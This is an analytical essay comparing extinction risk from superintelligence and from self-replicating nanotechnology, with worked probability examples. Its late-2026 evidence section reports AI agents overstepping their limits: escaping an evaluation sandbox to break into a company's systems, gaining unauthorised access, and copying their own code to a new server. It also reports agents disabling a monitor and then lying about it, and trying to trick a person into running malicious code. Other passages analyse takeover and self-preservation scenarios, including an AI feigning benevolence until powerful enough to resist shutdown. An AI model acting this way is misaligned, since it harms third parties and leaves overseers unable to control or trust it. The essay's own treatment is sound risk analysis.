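The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward a poor substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place.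 When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

These are small errors by weak systems. A sceptic can reasonably say that an inconsistent mix of learned tendencies is far from a single-minded paperclip maker. One reply is that such a mix does not amount to care for human welfare, and that nobody knows what the system would do with much more power. Neither side has a strong case, because the only direct evidence is the behaviour of existing systems, and nobody knows how far it applies to more powerful ones.

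### Why a side effect could be fatal

People need energy, land, water and a narrow range of temperatures. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that a superintelligence that controlled networks and robots might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes, which would make human survival unlikely. Its factories on Earth would also produce the waste heat that limited Freitas's replicators. But a machine that could run at high temperatures might have no reason to keep the planet cool enough for people.

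People could also interfere with a superintelligence's plans. A machine cannot make paperclips, or pursue any other goal, after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

This reasoning is most convincing for a goal without an upper limit. A machine that has to make exactly 100 paperclips seems to have little use for a planet's worth of resources. It might still resist anyone who tried to stop it at 99, or keep gathering resources to be more certain of its count, but it is much less clear that it would have to kill everyone.

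Another weakness is that keeping people alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Bostrom pointed out that the benefits of a friendly superintelligence might be so vast that a tiny share would give everyone a very long and good life. The same reasoning applies to a mostly indifferent one with the resources of the solar system, which could easily spare what people needed if it cared about them even slightly. Extinction therefore requires a goal that leaves people out almost completely or gives the machine a reason to treat them as a threat. A goal that merely ranked people low might not lead to extinction, although they would have no say in what happened to them.

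### The comparison with replicators

Most specialists think that a replicator able to eat the biosphere would have to be built deliberately. An unfriendly superintelligence could come from what Bostrom called a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. It could also come from harmful intent, if its makers built it to serve only themselves or someone instructed it to escape human control. Screening out fanatics and criminals would remove much of the danger from nanobots, but it would not reduce the risk of an honest mistake in building a superintelligence.

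A superintelligence could also respond to a defence. Freitas's condition for holding back replicators depends on how long a defender needs to find and disable one machine. Defenders could shorten that time by capturing a few specimens and studying the design. The people who released the replicators might produce a new version, but the replicators would not change their own behaviour. A superintelligence would study its opponents, and it could hide, spread copies of itself or try to divide the people working against it, so a defence that worked at first might later fail.

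An unfriendly superintelligence is harder to prepare for than a replicator. Freitas could work out the weight of nets and the number of monitoring robots decades before anyone might need them, because a replicator has to gather certain elements, travel and give off heat. A superintelligence obeys the same physics, but nobody can say in advance which technology it would use, or whether that would include nanotechnology. The defence therefore has to be mostly in place before the machine is running. Developers can try to give it good goals and limit its access and permissions. They can also test it, though a system that behaves well only during tests would pass. Unlike designers of an active shield, who have no replicator to practise on, they can practise on weaker AI systems.

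The two technologies also differ in how much a safe version would protect against other risks. A safe assembler does not stop someone else from building a dangerous replicator unless its owners use it to make a shield, and a shield against nanobots would do little against a superintelligence. Bostrom thought a friendly superintelligence could reduce or remove many other existential risks, including the use of nanotechnology in war and terrorism. If it had no rivals, it could presumably also stop anyone from building an unfriendly one. But people might be unable to correct such a powerful machine if they later found that they had got its goals slightly wrong.

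The danger from replicators grows with the number of people who own an assembler, since one release may be enough to cause extinction. One mistake by the first project to build a superintelligence may also be enough, if Bostrom is right that the first would probably have no rival. Few organisations are in a position to make that mistake. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a small number of developers is less reassuring than a small number of assembler owners would be, because few people would be willing to release a nanobot, whereas a competent team could give a system the wrong goal simply because it does not know how to do better. Developers also train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in the method could affect all of them.

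If Hanson is right that progress will be slower, no single project decides the outcome and the number of owners matters again. Some developers already publish the trained weights of their models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A dangerous system released this way would spread much as Bostrom feared assemblers would.

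### What would survive

Unlike grey goo, which would leave nothing on Earth that could think, a paperclip maker would leave an Earth-originating mind far more capable than any human one. On a literal reading, the paperclip maker would not "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life", because it would be an example of such life, or at least of Earth-originating intelligence.

A future of paperclip factories falls under the second half of Bostrom's definition. It would drastically curtail what intelligent life from Earth might have become. The loss would be permanent because the machine would resist any attempt to change its goal and might be strong enough to succeed.

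This helps to explain why Bostrom listed faulty superintelligence twice in 2002, once as a sudden extinction (a bang) and once as a narrow, undesirable future (a shriek). A shriek requires some form of "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than people have now. In a footnote, he considered a superintelligence that holds humanity back forever, and wrote that this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as posthumanity itself. So he seems to have been willing to count a sufficiently advanced machine as posthumanity, even if it had replaced its makers.

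The two entries therefore overlap. Bostrom ranked bangs by how likely they were to end Earth-originating intelligent life, but the superintelligence that built the giant calculating device might still be thinking after all humans were dead. The same event could be classed as a bang if only human survival counts, or as a shriek if the machine's survival counts too. Bostrom did not discuss this overlap.

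Other shrieks are easier to distinguish from extinction because people survive them. Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions a "false utopia", which people might now judge desirable but would turn out to have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a reason to expect this kind of error, which is that human values are complicated and have changed over time. An AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could also impose its own narrow values on everyone. The only replicator scenario that might resemble these is a tyranny set up by the winner of a nanotechnological war.

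Whether the machine's survival makes human extinction any less bad depends on what kind of mind it is. Bostrom left open whether an artificial intellect would be conscious. Yudkowsky and colleagues think the values of future intelligences are what is at stake for humanity, so a brilliant mind that valued only paperclips would be no consolation. The example is useful partly because almost nobody would defend making paperclips as an ultimate goal. Someone who regards intelligent machines as possible heirs to humanity might think better of a successor that was curious or capable of friendship.

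A paperclip maker that expanded into space could cause a larger loss than replicators, because it would threaten colonies on other planets and any life elsewhere. Wind-blown nanobots would stay on Earth, so a self-sufficient colony on another planet might survive them, and they would not endanger extraterrestrial life.

### Evidence from AI systems in late 2026

Nobody has built an assembler, but many people use AI agents, which can plan and act on a computer with little supervision. Researchers can therefore look for early signs of the behaviour predicted in the argument about superintelligence.

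The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that lets it do so. The report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities. It also found that researchers disagree widely about the future. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

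In one experiment the report describes, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, a model took code that researchers had presented as its own and copied it to a new server. But models could not reliably get through steps such as the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they tended to lose track of what they were doing on long tasks.

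Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how strong the evidence from such experiments is. They rated 19 studies by whether each measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability being tested and applied outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. No study was sound enough to support a stronger judgement that a dangerous property was present.

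The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models can now regularly tell when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues, however, rated the broader property of situational awareness "weakly implausible", because the best study found evidence against it and the others could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so newer ones may differ.

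In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI called the actions an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the evaluation. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the agents communicated through unauthorized channels and that OpenAI first noticed unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

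Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests. In *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen an agent try to trick a person into running malicious code. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists further incidents with models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nearly all happened during evaluations or training.

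These incidents support parts of the argument about superintelligence. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. The agents had a narrow task and gained access to other computers as a means to it, which is a small example of a system acquiring resources because they are useful. Specialists had designed the barriers that failed, and the delay before anyone noticed weakens the case for expecting monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

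But the agents were not superintelligent, and the incidents do not establish that anyone can build a superintelligence or that AI systems have lasting goals of their own. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* (2026), by a manager at a security company, stresses that the models were pursuing the objectives people had assigned to them. In some cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open. A system that attacks a real target because it was wrongly told it was in a simulation poses a different problem from one that knowingly defies its makers.

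Above all, people regained control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, which is defensible if the phrase means that an operator temporarily cannot direct or stop a system. The events do not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the findings so far as evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. But it relies on the earlier report to judge current abilities, so it is not much of an independent check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. People could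 still recover from such a disaster.

Developers do not always know why an agent misbehaves. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected, but was not certain, that this new kind of unsafe behaviour was a side effect of safety training that taught the model to resist hidden instructions from outsiders.

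Some people now wrongly attribute events to superintelligence. When several large American organisations had computer failures that November, the US homeland security secretary said that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators and the companies traced the problems to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

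We will probably learn more about how AI agents behave as more incidents occur, but some of the most important evidence may remain unavailable. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. To find out for certain whether an AI system could escape and stay beyond human control, researchers would have to give it a real chance to do so.

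## Whether a superintelligence would need nanotechnology

Bostrom listed nanotechnology and superintelligence as separate causes of extinction, but an unfriendly superintelligence might build replicators and kill everyone with them, in which case both entries would describe the same disaster. Some writers on AI risk use nanotechnology to explain how an AI could act within days. Others use it to explain how an AI could survive without human workers, or just as an example of what a very intelligent machine might invent. If assemblers are impossible, some of these arguments would be weakened much more than others.

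### Nanotechnology as a source of speed

Yudkowsky gave a detailed version of the argument in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He started by pointing out that the brain is slow. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. He argued that physics would allow a brain of the same size to run a million times faster. Such a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in eight and a half hours.

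Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence that could act only through slow human hands would look for "rapid infrastructure", meaning any way of changing the world quickly and on a large scale. He compared its position to that of a human civilisation locked in a box, whose only contact with the outside world was through mechanical arms that moved a few microns a second. The people in the box would put all their ingenuity into building faster arms.

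Molecular nanotechnology would suit a superintelligence that wanted to act in the physical world as fast as it thinks. Drexler's proposed manipulators would perform a million operations a second, so they could keep up with a mind running a million times faster than ours. Atoms are also precise, ready-made parts, so the machinery could copy itself and grow exponentially. Yudkowsky imagined that a fast AI might develop the technology in about a week, or some 19,500 years of its own thinking time. After that, it could act before anyone had time to respond.

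Speed would also matter in a contest between AIs. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI develops nanotechnology six hours before its rival and uses the lead to disable the rival's research. Hanson expects many systems to improve together, but that would offer little protection if such a short lead could decide the contest.

How plausible this is depends partly on what we compare a superintelligence to. Yudkowsky thought an AI resembling a hostile human genius would be a fairly mild danger, but one resembling a civilisation from a century or a millennium in the future would be much worse, since people expect such a civilisation to have inventions like molecular nanotechnology. This comparison assumes that the technology is possible and that a future civilisation would develop it mainly by thinking.

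Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology as one possible route, writing that "there may be other ways" to get fast manipulators. He also warned about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more probable when it contains more detail, although each added detail can only make it less probable. A review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) on the blog Bayesian Investor found some of his claims about the speed of a takeover implausible. The reviewer added that his argument needed only the first AI to have a large advantage, which depends much less on speed.

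### Independence from human industry

Bostrom gave nanotechnology a narrower role in *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides an AI takeover into four phases. In the first three, according to a reader's summary of the book (2020), the AI relies on its programmers, then takes over the work of improving itself, and then prepares its plan in secret. It might get money or military equipment by hacking, or talk people into helping it. In the last phase, it acts openly. Bostrom suggested that the AI, already powerful by other means, might then attack with self-replicating weapons, either biological or nanotechnological, because a tiny initial stock could multiply to cover the world.

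In "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to solve a different problem, an AI's dependence on people. *One does not simply replace the humans* quotes his second point, that a sufficiently capable AI with a modest connection to the world could easily gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". That infrastructure includes power stations, mines, chip factories and the people who run them. An AI that killed everyone before it could replace those people would soon have no electricity or spare parts.

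Nanotechnology would remove this dependence. The machines in Yudkowsky's example would copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, like the "gray dust" that Freitas described. The AI would need a little help at the start from someone who did not know what the work was for. It could then kill everyone without damaging its own prospects.

Yudkowsky called this nanobot scenario his "lower-bound model", according to *Contra EY*, a critical reply from the following week. He meant that a superintelligence would probably think of something better, so this was the least people should expect. But we have to be confident of a lower bound, and the National Research Council's committee found that nobody could yet reliably predict how such machines would perform. The nanobots are therefore a guess about what may be possible, and if they cannot work, the real lower bound is weaker.

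Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely less on any particular technology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue in the chapter "We'd Lose" that people would not win a conflict with a superintelligence. Then, under the heading "One Extinction Scenario", they tell a long story in which an AI called Sable gains much of its power through computers, human helpers and an engineered disease. They offer the story as only one way things might go, so a flaw in Sable's methods would not refute their main argument.

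### Whether thinking can replace experiment

*Contra EY* asked whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. Some critics think it could not, and they have a good reason, because even a perfect reasoner can infer only what its data imply. Some sequence of steps might lead to a nanofactory, but existing scientific measurements might not contain enough information to identify it. In that case, the AI would have to test many designs and use the results to improve its simulations, as human researchers do.

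A simple formula shows how much this would slow it down:

T = C/s + N · d

Here T is the total time, C is the thinking required at human speed, s is how many times faster the AI thinks, N is the number of experiments it must do one after another, and d is the time each takes. If the project needs 10,000 years of human thought and the AI thinks a million times faster, the thinking takes less than four days. With five rounds of week-long experiments, the project takes between five and six weeks. With 200 rounds, it takes almost four years, and thinking even faster would hardly shorten it.

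Judging by these numbers, which are invented, the dispute seems to be mostly about N. Yudkowsky's estimate of a week requires the AI to get almost everything right on the first attempt. A superintelligence would probably need fewer rounds than people do, because it could choose more informative experiments and run many at once. But when one experiment depended on the result of another, it would have to run them in sequence. Moriarty's team gave up on diamond because it could not see the surface properly. A superintelligence might have thought of a better instrument, but somebody would still have had to build and test it.

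Another objection is that the chemistry may be too hard to calculate. The person who started the discussion *For FAI*, who had some background in materials science, compared building with molecules to making Lego structures by shaking the bin while blindfolded. The Schrödinger equation, which governs atoms and electrons, rapidly becomes harder to solve as the number of particles grows. Even in a simple model where each particle has two possible states, an exact description of 300 particles can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No ordinary computer could store that many numbers, however cleverly it was programmed.

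This rules out exact calculation in general, but chemists get useful answers from approximations, and an AI could choose structures that are easy to predict. The harder problem is reliability, because each reaction would have to work almost every time. An approximation could be good enough to find a promising reaction but much too crude to show that the reaction is that reliable.

Protein folding provides some evidence for both sides. In simplified models, no known method finds a protein's most stable shape quickly in every case. Critics sometimes argued from this that even a superintelligence would struggle. But natural proteins fold in a fraction of a second to a few minutes, so the cases that matter may be much easier than the worst ones. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them.

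Yudkowsky was therefore right to expect AI to make great progress on a problem that many people had thought intractable. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. Nobody has a comparable set of results for building with diamond, because researchers have done so few experiments. AlphaFold is good evidence that an AI can find patterns people have missed in a large body of data, but much weaker evidence that an AI could do without the data.

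One commenter on *For FAI* pointed out that Jones thinks Drexler's machines would be very difficult rather than impossible to develop, and suggested that a superintelligence might develop them more easily. A superintelligence probably would if the main obstacle is a lack of good ideas. Its advantage would be smaller if the obstacle is slow experiments, and it would have no advantage if the machines cannot work at all.

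### How much a doubtful example matters

*For FAI* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The poster accepted that a machine smarter than people could take control of the Earth by manipulating humans, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies. They could think of few objections to superhuman AI but many to programmable replicators. On this view, writers who combined the two were attaching a doubtful claim to a stronger one. The poster was nervous about showing such writing to colleagues, and said they would have dismissed the whole subject as science fiction if they had come across the nanobots first.

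The book by Yudkowsky and Soares had a similar effect on some readers, even though they presented its story as fiction. Some members of *AI book club* found the Sable story engaging, while others called it "bad science fiction". A reader's annoyance does not make AI any safer, but people who cannot judge an author's claims about superintelligence may reasonably look at the claims they can judge, which for a chemist are the claims about chemistry.

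Several people replied to the poster that nanotechnology was just one example. One said that an AI could invent a powerful new technology or use an existing one in a new way, and that with a dozen such options, at least one would probably work. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances for each route. With five routes that each have a 30% chance of working, P is about 83%. Ruling one of them out reduces it only to 76%. But suppose nanotechnology has a 90% chance and each of four alternatives has only 5%. P is then about 92%, and ruling out nanotechnology reduces it to 19%. The reply is a good one for people who had several plausible routes in mind from the start. It does not help people who were convinced mainly by the nanobots.

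The routes may not be independent either. If nanotechnology fails because a superintelligence needs long series of experiments to develop it, the same need would slow the development of any other radically new technology. It would hinder persuasion or hacking much less, because an AI can learn quickly from its attempts at those.

Commenters on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal's survey of the experimental record, used an analogy to argue about whether ruling out nanotechnology would make a superintelligence less dangerous. Suppose someone warns that a lone saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever asked how, answers that he will blow up the boiler. Learning that one person cannot blow up the boiler is then at least some evidence that the ship is safe. In another version, the saboteur is MacGyver, the television hero who improvises his way out of trouble, and the warning is a 43-point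 argument like "AGI Ruin". Someone who knows what MacGyver can do might still expect the ship to sink after learning that the boiler is safe. The question is then how good the evidence is that a superintelligence would be that resourceful.

Some defenders think examining particular methods is the wrong approach. If Drexler had died before he thought of molecular nanotechnology, they argue, people might have considered only cyberattacks and concluded that AI was not very dangerous. Similarly, a chimpanzee that listed the ways humans might threaten chimpanzees would have missed guns and bulldozers. These defenders prefer to look at the precedent of humans, a more intelligent species that reshaped the planet.

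A critic answered that this reasoning could explain away any evidence. If someone rules out one method, a defender can say that the AI would think of another. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and human history give some reason to expect surprises, so a defender doesn't have to name the method. But failed examples should still weaken the defender's case somewhat. One defender conceded that if nobody could find any case where greater intelligence would help an attacker, this would be evidence against the danger. People can easily find such cases in hacking, persuasion and weapons research. There is weaker evidence that intelligence can quickly get around nearly every physical obstacle.

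### A takeover without assemblers

Even if molecular nanotechnology is impossible, a superintelligence could gain control of human institutions by earning or stealing money, breaking into computers and persuading people to work for it. AI agents have already broken into real organisations' computers, whereas nobody has built a replicator. An AI could also use engineered microbes, which do not depend on any of Drexler's proposals. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. An AI might therefore be very dangerous well before it could invent a nanofactory.

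Without nanotechnology, the argument that an AI could take over suddenly and without human help becomes much weaker. Until the AI had enough robots to run mines, factories and power stations, it would need people alive and working. It could probably conceal its aims from many of them, but it would have to give many instructions, and each would be a chance for somebody to notice. Building the robots would take years unless industry was already highly automated. During that time, people might shut the AI down or a rival might catch up, so an initial lead of six hours would matter very little.

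Everyone would also be less likely to die at once. An AI that depended on human workers would have a reason to control them first and decide later whether to keep them alive. People might lose power over the future long before they died, and might even survive indefinitely under the AI's control. In Bostrom's terms, some of the risk would move from bangs to shrieks, though the outcome could still be an existential catastrophe.

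Some forms of nanotechnology would free an AI from industry but work fairly slowly. One contributor to *For FAI* imagined machinery that copied itself no faster than bacteria and needed electricity and purified materials. With it, an organised effort resembling a mine or a construction site might take a planet apart over a few decades. The biologist in the same discussion expected cell-like systems, which would have to either devote much of their machinery to sustaining themselves or rely on a lot of outside equipment. In the second case, they would not free an AI from industry, although they might reduce the number of people it needed.

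A critic of AI risk on LessWrong argued that AI compares differently with other dangers if it lacks nanotechnology. An AI that could only attack infrastructure through computers might cause damage similar to that of a severe solar storm, and protecting power grids might help against both. This seems right for a weak AI that does its damage and stops. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, which, unlike a solar storm, could study the repairs and attack again. But the critic was right that the sudden and total destruction in the nanotechnology scenario makes AI look very different from other risks, and that people should not keep this impression if they stop assuming nanotechnology.

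### Counting one catastrophe twice

When people list the two risks separately and add them up, they may count the same catastrophe twice. If A is a catastrophe caused by an unfriendly superintelligence and N is one in which nanotechnology does the damage, then

P(A or N) = P(A) + P(N) − P(A and N)

Suppose the risk of extinction from unfriendly superintelligence is 10% and the risk from nanotechnology is 5%, but in three of those five percentage points an AI is using the nanotechnology. The combined risk is then 12%. Adding the two figures gives 15% because it counts the shared three points twice. These numbers are only an illustration, but the error from double counting could be large if most of the danger from nanotechnology comes from its use by AI.

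Bostrom's 2002 list mostly avoids this problem if we classify each disaster by who started it. His examples of deliberate misuse involve human culprits, so an AI attack using replicators would fall under badly programmed superintelligence. But he did not state this rule, and someone asked separately about "nanotechnology" and "AI" might reasonably count the attack in both answers.

The two risks can also be related even when they are separate events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. It treats AI takeover and nanotechnology as separate challenges within that period. For example, a government might start a war using assemblers that an obedient AI had helped it design. AI would have made that war possible without an unfriendly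 superintelligence being involved.

This makes it more likely that both dangers will arise in the same futures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI greatly speeds up research, that each danger then independently has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, and that neither catastrophe can happen without the speedup. Each catastrophe then has an overall probability of 10%. If the two were fully independent, the chance of at least one would be 19%, but here it is 15%, because both risks are concentrated in the same fifth of possible futures.

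Nanotechnology could also contribute to the risk from AI. Umbrello and Baum include AI among the areas that atomically precise manufacturing could affect. In a scenario in Yudkowsky's chapter, an international consortium prevents accidental and malicious releases of replicators, but very powerful nanocomputers become widely available. Somebody then uses them to build an unfriendly AI by brute force, without understanding how to make it safe. Because no nanobots attack anyone, classifying disasters by the weapon used would attribute this one entirely to AI, even though nanotechnology had made it easier.

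The overlap also affects how much a precaution would reduce the risk. In the example with a combined risk of 12%, ensuring that no superintelligence was unfriendly would remove ten percentage points, including the three in which an AI used nanotechnology. Preventing anyone from building an assembler would remove the two points due to people, but probably not all of those three, because a superintelligence without nanotechnology might find another way to cause extinction.

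## Which technology should come first

If people are going to build both assemblers and superintelligence, they may still be able to influence which arrives first. In 2002, Bostrom doubted that anyone could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential. He instead proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from others. In biotechnology, governments could promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, they would try to deploy defences before many independent powers had the means to attack.

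Yudkowsky took a similar approach in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. He pointed out that a small group can speed up a technology by itself, but slowing one down takes the cooperation of most developers, and halting it usually takes all of them. He also doubted that defences against nanotechnology would arrive before the weapons. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, people used smallpox in war before there was a vaccine, and no shield can yet stop a nuclear explosion.

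### The case for superintelligence first

Bostrom thought a superintelligence could help with this problem. It could advise governments, and it would speed up research on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period of vulnerability before a shield was ready. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so they might as well do it early and have its help with everything else. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimise the overall risk. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, since people who survived nanotechnology would still have to deal with AI.

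Suppose that without a superintelligence, researchers would need ten years to get from the first dangerous replicator to a working shield, with a 1% chance each year that somebody releases a replicator. The risk over those ten years is nearly 10%. A superintelligence that made research ten times faster would cut the period to one year and the risk to 1%. But it would also bring the first dangerous replicator sooner, and if it gave many more people access to assemblers, the risk in that one year could be much higher than 1%.

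We can use these figures to make the argument about order more precise. Let s be the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI if superintelligence comes first, and s′ the risk if it comes second. Let n be the risk from nanotechnology if people face it without a superintelligence, and n′ the risk if they have one to help. The chance of surviving both technologies is then

AI first: (1 − s)(1 − n′)

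Nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − s′)

Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 20% if it comes first (s), and the risk from nanotechnology is 10% if it comes first (n) but 1% if it comes after AI (n′). The chance of survival with AI first is then 0.80 × 0.99, or 79.2%. With nanotechnology first, it is only 72% if AI is just as dangerous when it comes second. Nanotechnology first is better only if the delay cuts the risk from AI (s′) below 12%.

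More generally, the delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than

(1 − s)(n − n′)/(1 − n)

With the same values for nanotechnology, the result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

| AI risk if AI comes first (s) | Chance of surviving both, AI first | Nanotechnology first is better if s′ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | never better |
| 20% | 79% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
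| 80% | 20% | 78% |

Two people could agree about nanotechnology and still disagree about which technology should come first, because a superintelligence can protect people from nanobots only if they survive the superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% should want AI first even if a delay would make AI perfectly safe. Someone who puts it at 80% should prefer nanotechnology first if the delay would reduce the risk from AI by just over two percentage points.

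### What the calculation assumes

All these numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that people will build both technologies, with a clear interval between them. A talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007) described AI and nanotechnology as "closely connected technologies". If a superintelligence could develop assemblers in a week, as Yudkowsky imagined, nanotechnology would follow AI almost immediately. An AI too weak to count as a superintelligence might also help people design assemblers. In that case, speeding up AI would bring nanotechnology before superintelligence, and people would face it without the protection that Bostrom wanted.

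The low value of n′ also assumes that a superintelligence which does not destroy humanity will protect it. That seems right for a friendly superintelligence without rivals. But one that obeyed a single government might help it build nanotechnological weapons, and several competing superintelligences might speed up an arms race. *Nanotech and AI*, an essay by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, compares humanity to children lost in woods full of wolves and bears. Giving the children guns might or might not help them, but well-built AI would be like giving them an adult. The comparison summarizes Bostrom's hope well, but it assumes that people know how to build such an AI.

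The term s has to include attacks in which an unfriendly superintelligence uses nanobots, and n has to cover only what people do with nanobots, so that no catastrophe is counted twice. The formula also leaves out every other danger, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and it assumes that people can choose the order without any drawbacks. A group that wanted nanotechnology first might have to hold back AI for decades until somebody invented an assembler.

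### Nanotechnology as a source of computing hardware

The 72% figure for developing nanotechnology first depends on the assumption that s′ is no higher than s. But s′ might well be higher, because mature molecular manufacturing would probably produce very powerful computers, which come first in Bostrom's 2003 list of the technology's uses. Yudkowsky thought a desktop machine built this way could probably exceed the processing power of all living human brains combined.

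More computing power makes it easier to build AI by brute force, but not easier to give it good goals. Yudkowsky called this a "negative interaction" in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. If nanocomputers raised s′ from 20% to 30%, the chance of surviving both technologies when nanotechnology comes first would fall from 72% to 63%.

Developers have since made great progress in AI with ordinary chips, so holding back nanocomputers would not necessarily hold back AI. But nanocomputers could still put advanced AI within reach of many more people. At present, a government that wants to control the most capable systems can start with a few companies and their very large data centres. It would have much more trouble if anyone with a desktop factory could make an equally powerful computer at home. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a similar warning about a long pause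 in AI development. If hardware kept improving during the pause, dangerous systems might eventually run on consumer machines, where nobody could govern them.

However, nanotechnology might make AI safer in ways that Bostrom did not discuss in 2002. He listed surveillance and the enhancement of human intelligence among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks, and molecular manufacturing might provide both. Tiny, cheap sensors could help inspectors find secret AI projects, and smarter researchers might be better at getting an AI's goals right. Yudkowsky accepted that smarter humans would make Friendly AI easier, but he doubted that enhancement would be safer than AI or arrive in time. His statement that he could not see how nanotechnology would help is a little too strong, because it might help indirectly, but only if people used it for these purposes before they used the extra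 computing power it provided to build AI.

### Uploading as an exception

Bostrom allowed one main exception to his preference for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, and it concerns uploading. Uploading transfers a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes closely enough to preserve the person's memories, skills and values. Uploads could run faster than biological brains, and engineers could give them more computing power, so uploading might be another way to reach superintelligence. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan a brain in the detail this requires, so someone who thinks it important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI has a reason to want nanotechnology first.

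Uploading is attractive because an upload would start with human values, whereas programmers would have to work out how to give values to an AI. But human values don't guarantee safety. In the same paper, Bostrom describes a selfish upload that improves itself until nobody can compete with it, prevents anyone else from uploading, and remakes the world to suit its preferences.

Yudkowsky also doubted that uploads could come first. Simulating a brain in full detail takes far more computing power than the brain's useful work requires, and improving the simulation would require a deep understanding of how brains produce intelligence. Anyone with that much hardware and knowledge could probably have built an AI already. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a jumbo jet, which would be harder than building the jet. He warned that brains did not evolve to be modified, so an enhanced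 upload might go insane.

Bostrom returned to the question in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he thought uploads would probably reduce the danger of the first transition to minds smarter than humans. But somebody might later build an AI that surpassed the uploads, which would be a second transition. Fast and numerous uploads might handle that second transition better than people could, since the AI would be less far ahead of them. Bostrom was unsure whether the uploading route would be safer overall.

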